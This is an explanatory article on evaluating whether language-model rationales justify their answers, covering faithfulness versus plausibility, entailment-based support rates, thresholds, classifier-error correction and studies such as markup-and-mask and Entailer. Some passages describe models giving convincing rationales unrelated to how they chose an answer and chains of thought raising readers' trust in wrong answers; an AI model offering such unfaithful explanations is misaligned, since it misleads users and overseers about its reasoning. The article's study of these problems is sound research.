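# Do generated rationales justify their answers? Entailment-based support rates and human judgement

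## What does it mean for a rationale to justify an answer?

A language model often writes some reasoning or explanation with its answer, which researchers call a *rationale*. For example, if someone asks whether a parcel will fit through a letterbox, the model may compare the two sets of measurements and then answer "yes". A rationale that works towards the answer step by step is a *chain of thought*. Chains of thought became common in 2022, after researchers found that prompting a model to write down its steps made its answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions more accurate. Today's reasoning models write long ones unprompted.

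The word "rationale" had a narrower meaning before that. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations, uses it for snippets of the input that human annotators marked as supporting an output. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, distinguishes these highlights from free-text explanations, which may use words and facts from outside the input. Most rationales people see now are free text, though some systems still quote passages.

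Readers treat a rationale both as evidence that the answer is right and as a record of how the model reached it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how far rationales sway people who cannot check the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged AI answers to eight problems, most of them from the harder material in an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and, by the study's accuracy figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. A group that also saw the full chain of thought accepted 76% and 55%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such text raises acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the rise on wrong answers is very small and, with about 25 people in each group, could be chance. The study gives firmer support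 for the claim that readers treat a rationale as evidence. Fewer seem to consider it a good record, since participants rated chains of thought and their summaries the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

Researchers can check whether a rationale is good evidence for an answer by using an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one text follows from another, or by asking human raters whether the rationale supports the answer. The two methods can give different results, partly because "justifies the answer" covers several properties, and a rationale can have some without the others.

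### Five properties

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Does the answer match the facts, or the passage that the question is about? |
| The rationale is true | Is every statement in the rationale true? |
| The rationale is sufficient | Does the rationale contain enough information to establish the answer without outside help? |
| The rationale is plausible | Does the rationale convince the person reading it? |
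| The rationale is faithful | Does the rationale accurately reflect the process that produced the answer? |

A model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" and writes that Canberra is the country's largest city and that the largest city is the capital. The answer is correct, and the rationale is sufficient because its two statements would establish the answer if they were true, but both are false. A different rationale, "Canberra lies inland, between Sydney and Melbourne", is true but insufficient, because many other towns lie there too.

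Another model answers "Sydney" because Sydney is a famous city with a parliament building. This rationale is true and a visitor might well believe it, but the answer is wrong (the parliament is that of New South Wales). A rationale can also be true and support a correct answer, yet seem implausible. For example, the longitudes of Reno, Nevada (about 119.8 degrees west) and Los Angeles (about 118.2 degrees west) show that Reno is farther west, but a reader who pictures all of California as lying west of Nevada may still refuse to believe it.

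A faithful rationale describes how the model reached its answer. A model biased towards the first option in any multiple-choice list might pick Canberra as Australia's capital because it is listed first, then give the rationale "Australia's capital is the city where the federal parliament sits, and it sits in Canberra." That rationale is true, sufficient and convincing, but unrelated to how the model made its choice. The rationale "Canberra was the first option" would be faithful, but it wouldn't persuade anyone that the answer is right.

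The properties are not wholly independent. If a rationale is true and strictly sufficient, the answer must be correct, so a wrong answer means that the rationale contains a false statement or a gap. A correct answer can accompany a rationale with or without these flaws.

The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong and the explanation unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation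 for the model's actual reasoning. They write that if the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome of all. They also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the distinction and adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

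Chains of thought invite the confusion because they often read like logical derivations, as *State over Tokens* (2025) observes. The terms add to it. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-line question for each of twelve qualities of a rationale. Its question for faithfulness is whether the model's actual computation "or the provided evidence" supports the rationale, so a rationale that fits the evidence but misdescribes the computation would pass. Its question for correctness covers both the steps and the answer, so it cannot pick out a right answer with a false rationale.

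Sufficiency has two definitions in the literature. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), a rationale is sufficient if a model that sees only the rationale makes nearly the same prediction as it would from the full input. Sufficiency then depends on the model, so a single suggestive word counts as a sufficient rationale if it is enough to produce that prediction. The definition in the table instead depends on whether the information in the rationale establishes the answer.

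A fair test of whether a rationale is sufficient includes the question and excludes only facts from elsewhere, because people write rationales to go with a question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) give the example of a question that asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", which makes little sense as a reason without the question. They trained models to choose the answer from human-written rationales, with and without the question. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.8% when the model could see the question. On a second dataset, whose annotators were told to write self-contained rationales, it rose by only one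 point.

Readers often fail to notice when a rationale is missing a premise or a step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral verdict on a scene, with a chain of thought that the researchers had either left intact or damaged. When the damaged chain contained a contradiction, 69% of readers reported an error. When the researchers had removed a premise or a step, which left the chain insufficient to support the verdict, only 39% did, compared with 16% for intact chains, and average agreement with the verdict barely changed. Readers of factual rationales may do better, since moral verdicts have no agreed answer to check against and Park and colleagues chose them as a worst case.

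### Entailment, deduction and support

With entailment, sufficiency becomes a relation between two texts, the rationale (the *premise*) and a sentence stating the answer (the *hypothesis*). In language processing, a premise entails a hypothesis if a careful reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition run by the US standards institute, gives this as the standard definition and adds that the reader may use background knowledge, provided that knowledge does not entail the hypothesis on its own.

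Textual entailment, the kind of entailment that language-processing researchers use, is looser than logical deduction. In formal logic, a conclusion follows from its premises only if the inference holds whatever the non-logical words mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an intermediate notion, semantic entailment, which fixes the meanings of the words and requires the conclusion to be true in every possible world where the premises are true. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight", although no rule of formal logic connects "thin" and "overweight". Textual entailment is looser still. The instructions for annotators in the early competitions, reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020), told them to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain,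 and to assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive.

In other respects, deduction is more permissive than textual entailment. A contradiction logically implies every sentence, and a few axioms imply theorems that take a hundred steps to prove. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that neither case counts as textual entailment, because an ordinary reader of the premise has no justification for drawing the conclusion. For the same reason, a rationale that lists sound premises but leaves the reader to find a long proof does not textually entail its answer.

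Everyday "support" is weaker than either, since it requires only that the evidence count in favour of a claim. A wet pavement supports the claim that it has rained, even though a street cleaner may have wet it. The border with entailment is not sharp. Korman and colleagues consider a man who entered a million-ticket raffle. He most likely lost, so "he lost" is entailed under the standard definition. They think this is a mistake, because the text leaves open who won. They propose that a premise entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. A rater asked "does this support the answer?" could reasonably say yes to both the raffle and the pavement.

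### Who is Fran's son?

A rationale can fail to justify an answer because one word is missing. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering system that adds clarifying notes to a passage, selects part of the annotated passage as its rationale, and answers from that part. The paper's error analysis includes the question "who is Fran's son?", about the characters of *A Christmas Carol*. The system selected a sentence in which a spirit reminds Scrooge that Fran is the mother of his nephew. According to the paper, the sentence would have been sufficient with a further note after "nephew".

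The published example ends there, but suppose the answer was "Fred". That is the nephew's name in Dickens (though Dickens spells the mother's name "Fan"), so the answer is correct. The rationale is also true to the story, but it is not sufficient. It establishes that Fran's son is Scrooge's nephew, which would entail the answer "Scrooge's nephew" but not the name "Fred". A reader of Dickens fills in the name, perhaps without noticing, and finds the rationale plausible, while someone who has never heard of Scrooge sees that a name is missing. Neither can tell by reading whether the rationale is faithful.

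The definition of entailment does not quite settle whether this rationale entails "Fred". Background knowledge may fill gaps, but the name of Scrooge's nephew is not common knowledge like the fact that companies have chief executives. Korman and colleagues meet a similar difficulty with the claim that a man from Tauranga is from New Zealand, which is obvious to New Zealanders and to few others. They make entailment relative to a group of readers. On that view, the rationale entails "Fred" for people who know the book but not for people in general. Even in the first group, however, someone who remembers that Fred is Fran's son can answer without the rationale, and NIST's condition excludes a hypothesis that background knowledge establishes alone. An entailment model may reject a rationale like this one while a human rater accepts it.

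### Guessable questions and answer leakage

A *guessable question* is one that a person or model can often answer from the question and general knowledge, without the rationale. "Who is Fran's son?" is guessable for anyone who knows the story, so guessability depends on who is answering as well as on the question. *Answer leakage* occurs when a rationale restates the answer or gives it away without giving a reason for it, as in "The answer is Fred, because Fran's son is Fred." Either can make a weak rationale look good, because the observer reaches the right answer and this is credited to the rationale.

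*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separates the quality of an explanation from the correctness of the answer when it measures how well the explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. One question asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The full human-written explanation is "being able to use", which is the text of a wrong option. The observers, a model in one test and a person in the other, chose correctly from the question alone but wrongly once they had the explanation. Nobody could tell from the correct answer alone that the question was guessable and the explanation misleading.

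Leakage is harder to define. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. By that test, about 85% of human explanations leaked on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a set of entailment problems. They do not regard leakage as a defect in itself, which is reasonable because an explanation that gives a full reason will usually reveal its conclusion too. For example, "If you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" points to the option "exhaustion" and also gives a reason for choosing it. Leakage is a problem when a rationale only restates the answer. *RORA* (2024), a paper on scoring free-text rationales, notes that such a rationale can score very well on a measure of how much it helps to predict the answer.

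Whether a rationale justifies an answer also depends on where it comes from. The sentence "Fran's son is Fred" is very strong evidence if a system quotes it from the passage it was searching, but it only repeats the answer if a model generates it without a source passage.

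## How does an entailment model compute a support rate?

A support rate is the share of rationales that an entailment model judges to entail the answers given with them. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Take the rationale as the premise.
2. Combine the question and the model's answer into a statement, which is the hypothesis.
3. Have the entailment model score how strongly the premise supports the hypothesis.
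4. Count the rationale as supporting its answer if the score is above a threshold.
5. Repeat this for every question and divide the number of supporting rationales by the total.

The hypothesis contains whatever answer the model gave, so a rationale that entails a wrong answer raises the rate as much as one that entails a right answer.

### Writing the hypothesis

Entailment models compare statements, and a bare answer such as "Fred" is not a statement. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used the template *The answer to "[question]" is "[predicted-answer]"*. For the rationale about Fran and Scrooge's nephew, which their system selected, the hypothesis would be *The answer to "who is Fran's son?" is "Fred"*. A template always keeps the question and answer intact, but the resulting sentences are stilted and probably unlike most of the models' training data.

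The alternative is a converter, a language model that rewrites the question and answer as an ordinary sentence, such as "Fred is Fran's son." Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained one on conversions that human annotators wrote. They tested whether an entailment model could check a question-answering system's answers against the text they came from. The check worked better with converted sentences than with the question and answer joined together.

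Converters sometimes fail in ways that could inflate a support rate. When a system answered "How old is the vice president of the United States?" with "Mike Pence", the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". Many texts of the time would entail that sentence, although the answer makes no sense. In another case, the converter copied part of a long question about Theodore Roosevelt's party and left out the answer, so the entailment model was no longer testing the answer. Such failures seem to be uncommon. When Chen, Choi and Durrett checked 300 of their checker's errors by hand, they traced only seven to conversion. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reused the converter in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* and warn that its mistakes carry over into test data and into any model trained on its output.

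### From a score to a rate

The entailment model can be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with a suitable prompt. A classifier usually divides its probability among "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and only the first normally counts as support. Sanyal and colleagues gave language models the premise and the hypothesis and asked whether the hypothesis was correct given the premise. They then computed

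s(p, h) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where p is the premise, h is the hypothesis, and P(Yes) and P(No) are the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of any probability that the model puts on other words. The usual threshold is 0.5, which a score exceeds whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No". For GPT-4, whose interface did not reveal these probabilities, they simply read off the yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

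Suppose that a model reads the rationale about Fran, with "Fred is Fran's son" as the hypothesis, and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.24 and "No" 0.56. The score is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30, so the rationale does not count as supporting the answer. If the rationale had included the missing note, so that it read "his nephew [Fred]", the probabilities might have been 0.72 and 0.08, for a score of 0.90. (All these figures are invented.)

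The threshold can greatly affect the support rate. Four rationales with scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 have a support rate of 75% at a threshold of 0.5, but 25% at 0.8. Averaging the scores instead gives 61%.

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) selected rationales for training small language models. They scored each rationale by averaging the outputs of three entailment classifiers, and kept those that passed a threshold of 0.9 on three tasks and 0.8 on a fourth. To set the threshold, they checked how many of their existing training examples would pass at each level and stopped just before the steepest drop in that number. A strict threshold makes sense for choosing training data, where a bad rationale may do more harm than the loss of a good one. But wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting rationales both distort a support rate, and a threshold of 0.9 could make the rate much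 too low.

The ZARA researchers called their score a measure of plausibility, but what it measures depends on how they turned each task into a premise and a hypothesis. One task is to pick the nonsensical sentence from a pair. The rationale "you can't drive a computer" is a good reason to pick "i drove my computer to the gas station" because it contradicts that sentence, so the researchers used the probability of contradiction as the score. In another task, the model decides whether a social media post is offensive. The premise was the post, and the hypothesis was "The post is offensive because" followed by the rationale. This tests whether the post supports the verdict and the rationale together, so the score is weak evidence of whether the rationale supports the verdict. The researchers caution that scores might not match human judgement on tasks that are hard to turn into a good premise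 and hypothesis.

### What goes into the premise

The simplest premise is the rationale alone, but evaluators may add the question or the source passage, or remove any closing statement of the answer from the rationale. This choice can change whether the same rationale counts as supporting its answer, as the Fran example shows.

| Premise | Does it establish that Fran's son is Fred? |
|---|---|
| The rationale: Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew | No, because the nephew's name is missing |
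| The question and the rationale | No, because the question does not name him either |
| The rationale with the note "[Fred]" after "nephew" | Yes |
| The rationale and a plot summary that calls Fred Scrooge's nephew | Yes, but the summary supplies the name |
| The rationale followed by "So the answer is Fred" | Yes, but only by stating the answer |

Adding the question to the premise makes no difference here, but it can matter when a rationale relies on the question's details. In an example from Sanyal and colleagues, the question is which skin surface will produce the most heat when Bob rubs his hands. The rationale for "dry palms" is only that dry surfaces are likely to cause more friction when rubbed. If the hypothesis includes Bob and the heat but the premise leaves out the question, a strict entailment model should reject this sensible rationale.

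A question can also bring a false assumption into the premise. Chen, Choi and Durrett describe a question asking which naval base fell to the Normans, paired with a sentence saying that Dyrrachium, an important naval base, "fell again to Byzantine hands". Their entailment model correctly rejected the answer "Dyrrachium". If the premise had included the question, a model might have treated it as given that some base fell to the Normans and accepted Dyrrachium because it was the only one mentioned.

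Adding the source passage is riskier because if the passage entails the answer by itself, any rationale will pass, including an empty one. However, a quoted sentence can be hard to interpret without its surroundings. Chen, Choi and Durrett handled this by training a second model to rewrite the sentence containing the answer so that it could stand alone, for example replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". The rewritten sentences worked better than the originals, although on two of the five datasets the full passage worked better still.

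Rewriting can add evidence as well as clarity. The note "[Fred]" explains who the nephew is, but it also supplies the answer. If the system being tested writes the note, as Eisenstein and colleagues' system was designed to do, the note is part of the rationale and should count in the system's favor. If the evaluator adds it while editing, the rationale gets credit for evidence it did not contain.

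Many chains of thought end with a phrase such as "so the answer is Fred", which entails the hypothesis whatever comes before it. An evaluator who wants to test the reasons should remove that phrase. Deleting the whole last sentence can remove a necessary premise as well, such as the first half of "the nephew is called Fred, so the answer is Fred". It can also leave the answer in the text if it appears earlier too.

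Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured the effect of masking explicit statements of preference in rationales. They studied language models that compare two responses to the same instruction, choose the better one or declare a tie, and give a rationale. Where human annotators disagreed with the model's verdict, an entailment classifier classified 65.8% of the rationales as implying that verdict. After masking, the rate was 59.0%. The stated verdict therefore accounts for only a small part of the rate here, though a rationale that praises one response may still reveal the verdict. The drop could be much larger for short factual answers, which a rationale can state without offering any reason.

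An evaluator can also check a rationale step by step. This shows where a chain breaks, but the entailment model's errors accumulate. If the model correctly accepts each sound step 95% of the time, independently, it accepts every step of a sound five-step chain only 77% of the time. The evaluator also has to decide which sentences count as steps. A test that required every sentence to follow from the previous ones would reject a good rationale such as "Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew. His nephew is Fred. So Fran's son is Fred." The first two sentences together entail the third, but the second is a new fact that does not follow from the first.

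### Choosing the entailment model

Trained classifiers do best on text like their training data. In 2024 tests by Sanyal and colleagues, a classifier trained on entailment datasets scored 0.92 on one fact-checking dataset, against 0.86 for GPT-4. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "support" and "not support". On a set of commonsense questions about short stories, the classifier scored 0.46 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. Both models are old now, but the classifier's narrowness is still a reason to be careful when applying one to a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences, because standard entailment datasets mostly have short premises.

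Prompted language models handle variety better, but they also use more outside knowledge. Sanyal and colleagues allow for this by defining the task as judging whether the premise and the system's internal knowledge together support the hypothesis. They expect a system to fill in facts about known people and events, so their test is looser than a test of whether the premise alone is sufficient. Language models also tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis is true according to their internal knowledge, which is known as attestation bias.

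The training labels also matter. Chen, Choi and Durrett found that classifiers trained only on standard entailment data were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they made extra training pairs from a question-answering dataset and labelled a pair as entailed if the answer was correct. One question asks who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. The correct answer is Ted Danson, but the text describes his character only as the designer of a Heaven-like utopia, not as the bad guy. Their rule would still label this pair as entailed. Training on these labels made the classifier better at recognising correct answers, but it may also have taught it to overlook missing evidence.

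The same conflict applies to 67 of the 300 errors, in which the classifier rejected a correct answer because the text did not support it. These rejections are errors if the aim is to find correct answers, but they are right for a support rate. Another 135 errors were mistakes about entailment, and only 18 came from converting questions or rewriting sentences, so a better entailment model would have helped more than a better converter.

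### Procedures in recent work

Mikhailov and colleagues still use a trained classifier, but without a fixed threshold. They give it the rationale and three hypotheses: that response A is better, that response B is better, and that the two are equally good. They take the hypothesis with the highest entailment probability as the verdict the rationale implies, and check whether it matches the model's actual verdict. This method suits tasks with a few possible answers, but it always selects one hypothesis, even if the rationale hardly supports any of them. If the only options for Fran's son were "Fred" and "Bob Cratchit", a slightly higher probability for "Fred" would be enough to make it the implied answer.

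*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model acts as a judge. The judge reads a question about an image and the rationale that another model wrote, then predicts the answer from the rationale without seeing the image. If its answer matches that of the model that wrote the rationale, the rationale presumably contained enough information. The procedure uses no hypothesis, so it avoids conversion errors, and hiding the image prevents the judge from using it to answer. The judge could still guess from the question, though, or copy the answer if the rationale states it.

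Some recent measures use entailment classifiers without testing whether the rationale supports the answer. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, split each response into sentences and count how often a classifier labels one sentence as contradicting the next. Unrelated adjacent sentences do not count as contradictions, and a one-sentence response gets a perfect score by convention, so the one-sentence Fran rationale would score 1.0 with any answer. The least accurate of the seven models they tested had the highest score. Şenol and colleagues say that a high score shows only that the classifier found no local contradiction, and it should not be reported as a support rate.

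### Correcting the rate for classifier error

Entailment models make mistakes in both directions. Let t be the share of supporting rationales that the model correctly accepts, and f the share of unsupporting rationales that it wrongly accepts. The observed support rate mixes the two:

observed = true rate × t + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − f) / (t − f)

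Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that the observed rate is 0.64, t is 0.85 and f is 0.05 (also invented values). The true rate is then 0.59 / 0.80, or about 0.74. Out of 100 rationales, about 74 support their answers. The model accepts 63 of those and one of the other 26, which makes 64. The observed rate is too low because the model rejects 11 rationales that support their answers and accepts only one that doesn't. With a more lenient model, the observed rate can be too high. If f were 0.40, the true rate would be 0.24 / 0.45, or about 0.53.

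Classifier error can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose one system quotes its sources and has an observed rate of 0.64, while another writes free text and has an observed rate of 0.60. If t is 0.85 for the quotations but 0.75 for the free text, and f is 0.05 for both, the true rates are about 0.74 and 0.79, so the second system is better despite its lower observed rate. Differences in style can plausibly have this effect. For example, the classifier that Eisenstein and colleagues used was trained without bracketed notes, though it accepted more rationales with notes than without.

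To estimate t and f, an evaluator needs a sample of rationales that people have labelled as supporting or not, and the sample should resemble the rationales under test. Figures from other samples may be far off. When Mikhailov and colleagues ran their classifier on human-written rationales, it recovered the writer's verdict 81–88% of the time in six languages but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. It predicted response A for all 13 Yoruba rationales in which the writer called response B the best in every respect. They left Yoruba out of the analysis, which was sensible because the correction divides by a number close to zero when t is close to f, and small sampling errors then become huge.

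### What shuffled rationales can measure

Shuffling estimates f without human labels, which are expensive. The evaluator pairs each answer with a rationale from a different question and counts how often the entailment model still predicts entailment. A random rationale almost never supports the answer, so nearly all of these predictions are mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues did this, the rate was below 1% for every group of rationales. This is good evidence that their classifier did not accept hypotheses regardless of the premise, either through a general bias towards entailment or because the answers were true.

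Shuffled rationales are easy to reject, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles the mistakes that matter most. The Fran question might be paired with an unrelated sentence about the composer Ravel entering a competition in 1905. The system's actual rationale mentions Fran and her child and lacks only the name. Another question in Eisenstein and colleagues' error analysis asks in which country a musician's troupe won a gold medal. The system selected a sentence that mentions the medal and competitors from "a variety of countries", but not where the event took place. Rationales that fail to support their answers are often relevant but insufficient in this way, because the system chose or wrote them for that question.

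Chen, Choi and Durrett tested an entailment classifier on this harder kind of text, using SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage even though the passage is on the right subject. A question-answering system proposed answers to those questions anyway, and the classifier rejected 78.5% of them and wrongly accepted the other 21.5%. Eisenstein and colleagues used a different classifier, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap between 21.5% and less than 1%. Still, Chen, Choi and Durrett's classifier was not weak for its time, as it had scored 90.2% on ordinary entailment examples.

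The corrected rate depends on the choice of f. With an observed rate of 0.64 and t at 0.85, an f of 0.01 from shuffling gives a true rate of 0.75, while an f of 0.215 gives 0.67. The right f depends on the mix of failures the system produces, and if most are near misses, it will be much closer to 0.215. An evaluator can estimate f in that case by taking rationales that do support their answers, removing the one detail each answer depends on, such as the note "[Fred]", and measuring the share that the model still accepts.

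## How often do generated rationales entail their answers?

Published support rates range from below 1% to above 99%, mostly because researchers count different things as support. In the most detailed study that uses an entailment model, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2022), the systems' rationales entailed their answers between 36% and 81% of the time.

### The markup-and-mask study

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted readers to be able to check an answer against a short piece of text. Their system adds bracketed notes (the markup) to a quoted sentence so that it can be understood when the rest of the passage is hidden (the mask). For example, the rationale for the question of who revived Eshmun is "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".

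The teacher model was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Given the whole passage and a few examples in its prompt, it added notes to each sentence, quoted the most relevant sentence and answered the question. It then answered again from the quoted sentence alone. The researchers kept the cases where both answers roughly matched the reference answer and trained a much smaller student model on them. The student writes its notes before it sees the question, then selects a rationale and answers using only the question and that rationale. They called the student "honest" because its answer has to pass through its rationale.

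They tested both models on two sets of questions about short passages. SQuAD questions can usually be answered from one sentence, while QuoRef questions require the reader to work out who or what a pronoun or description refers to. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| System | QuoRef: correct | QuoRef: support rate | SQuAD: correct | SQuAD: support rate |
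|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without markup | 57.9% | 36% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| Teacher with markup | 50.6% | 47% | 71.9% | 76% |
| Student with markup | 68.2% | 64% | 82.2% | 81% |

On QuoRef, the teacher often gave a correct answer with an inadequate rationale. Without markup, 57.9% of its answers were correct, but the entailment model accepted only 36% of its rationales. At least about 22% of the questions therefore had a correct answer and a rejected rationale. Some of those rejections are probably the entailment model's mistakes, but the teacher could also easily quote one sentence and find the answer in another. For the question about the country where a troupe won a gold medal, it could quote the sentence about the medal and read the country elsewhere in the passage, while a student that selected the same sentence would have to guess the country.

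This probably explains part of the student's lead over the teacher, but it is unclear how much, because the student had also trained on reference answers and on rationales that had led the teacher to roughly the right answer. The study included no trained student that wrote rationales with the passage in view, a comparison that would have separated the effect of hiding the passage from the effect of training.

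Hiding the passage lowered accuracy. A model of the same size that read the whole passage and gave no rationale answered 80.4% of QuoRef questions correctly, 12 points more than the student. On SQuAD the difference was one point.

### Why markup raises the rate

Markup raised the teacher's support rate on QuoRef by 11 points but lowered its accuracy by 7. Eisenstein and colleagues report that markup also raised the student's support rate, by 26% on QuoRef and 1% on SQuAD. The larger gain on QuoRef makes sense because its passages are longer and full of pronouns, while notes add little to sentences that already name everyone involved. The student added about 32 notes to each QuoRef passage, compared with about five for each SQuAD passage.

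Some of the rise may come from word matching. A note like "[Astarte]" puts the answer into the rationale, so an entailment model that responded mainly to matching words would also give a higher score. The shuffled rationales, of which fewer than 1% passed, cannot rule this out because a rationale from another question seldom contains the answer.

The notes were also incomplete compared with sentences that people had rewritten to stand alone. Measured by word overlap, about two-thirds of what the QuoRef student added matched the human additions, but it supplied only 22% of what people had added. The missing name in the Fran rationale is a failure of this kind. Other failures came from selecting the wrong sentence. For a question about which entity has a monopoly on initiating legislation, the student chose a sentence about the European Parliament's power to question and censure the Commission,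 even though the passage contains the words "the Commission has a monopoly on initiating legislation".

### Did the rationales help people?

Eisenstein and colleagues ran an experiment with human raters on 470 QuoRef questions. They picked questions for which three systems gave the same answer: the student with markup, a version without markup, and the model that read the whole passage. Half of the answers were correct. All raters saw the question, the passage and the answer. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the rationale highlighted in the passage, and a third saw the highlighted rationale and the notes. Each question received 18 ratings in each condition, for about 25,000 ratings in all.

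Raters took a median of 322 seconds to work through each set of five questions without a rationale. Highlighting saved 21.2 seconds, and highlighting with notes saved 36.2 seconds. Both savings were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

Rationales also made raters more accurate. The log-odds of a correct judgement rose by 0.24 with highlighting alone and by 0.16 with highlighting and notes, and again the two did not differ significantly. These gains are small, as a rater who would be right 70% of the time without a rationale would be right about 75% of the time with highlighting and 73% with both.

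Raters marked the answer "correct" or "incorrect" based on the passage. They were not asked whether the rationale supported the answer, so the experiment produced no human support rating to compare with the 64%. A rater could rightly mark "Fred" as correct after finding the name elsewhere in the passage, even though the rationale lacks it. In the experiment, the rationales helped raters check answers, perhaps only because they pointed to the right part of a long text.

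The researchers also tested whether rationales could help detect wrong answers automatically. They compared the student's answer with that of the model that had read the whole passage. On QuoRef the two agreed on 74% of questions, and the full-passage model was right on 88% of those, compared with 58% of the rest. But that model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right better than agreement did on QuoRef, and about as well on SQuAD, without needing a rationale.

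### Answers from memory and invented details

The student cannot see the passage when it answers, but it may use facts it learned in its original training. To test for this, Eisenstein and colleagues replaced names in the SQuAD passages and reference answers with others of the same broad type, for example changing Winston Churchill to Patti Smith, or AT&T to the New York Knicks. A model that relied on facts from its original training would still answer "Churchill" and be wrong.

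All the models scored 3–4 points lower on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, and about the same on exact matches. Some of the substitutions made the text ungrammatical, which may account for part of the drop. The models seem to have relied mainly on the text they were given. However, an average over all questions is weak evidence about the minority with insufficient rationales, where memory would matter most. The test also used SQuAD, whereas insufficient rationales were more common on QuoRef.

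When the rationale lacked the necessary information, the student often invented it, according to the paper's error analysis. In one example, the question was which competition Ravel entered for the last time in 1905. The selected sentence includes the words "competed for the last time, causing a furore", but doesn't name the competition. Any name the student gives must come from memory or a guess, and the support rate counts it as unsupported either way because the rationale doesn't entail it.

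### Chains built to entail the answer

Another approach is to search for a rationale that entails the answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, described a system that takes each candidate answer, writes premises that might establish it, and then scores its own work. The score of a simple chain is

(product of the premise scores) × (entailment score)

where a premise score is the model's confidence that the premise is true, and the entailment score is its confidence that the premises together establish the answer. Two premises scored at 0.90 and 0.95 and an inference scored at 0.90 would give about 0.77 (invented numbers). The system can support a doubtful premise with further premises, and it chooses the answer with the best chain. For example, it was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct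 electricity.

Six annotators from the researchers' own institute read Entailer's one-step chains for 100 correct answers to school science questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70% of cases, compared with 34% for explanations from an earlier system called Macaw. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises to be correct. These are human ratings of correct answers only, so they are not comparable with the support rates above. Nearly 30% of the chains did not convince the annotators, even though Entailer had already discarded those it scored poorly.

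Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the same model got right when it answered directly. In a third of them, the reasoning was valid but a premise was false. In 20%, a premise nearly repeated the answer (answer leakage). In another 9%, the chain argued backwards, for instance that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can supply heat, when these premises show only that a fire would be enough.

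### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies have a language model judge whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, a weaker requirement than entailment. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) analysed about 65,000 chains of thought from six Llama and Qwen models, which answered multiple-choice questions in six languages on subjects such as history and government. They translated the chains into English, removed the final answer, and had a judge infer which option the remaining text supported. They counted a mismatch if the judge chose an option other than the model's answer or found the text inconclusive.

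The mismatch rate was between 0.9% and 3.1% in English and between 8.5% and 13.3% in Korean, depending on the model. Mismatches were much more common when the model's answer was wrong, at 3–13% in English and 18–28% in Korean. One model, Qwen3-32B, ran both with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced its mismatch rate in every language except Ukrainian, where the two rates were nearly equal.

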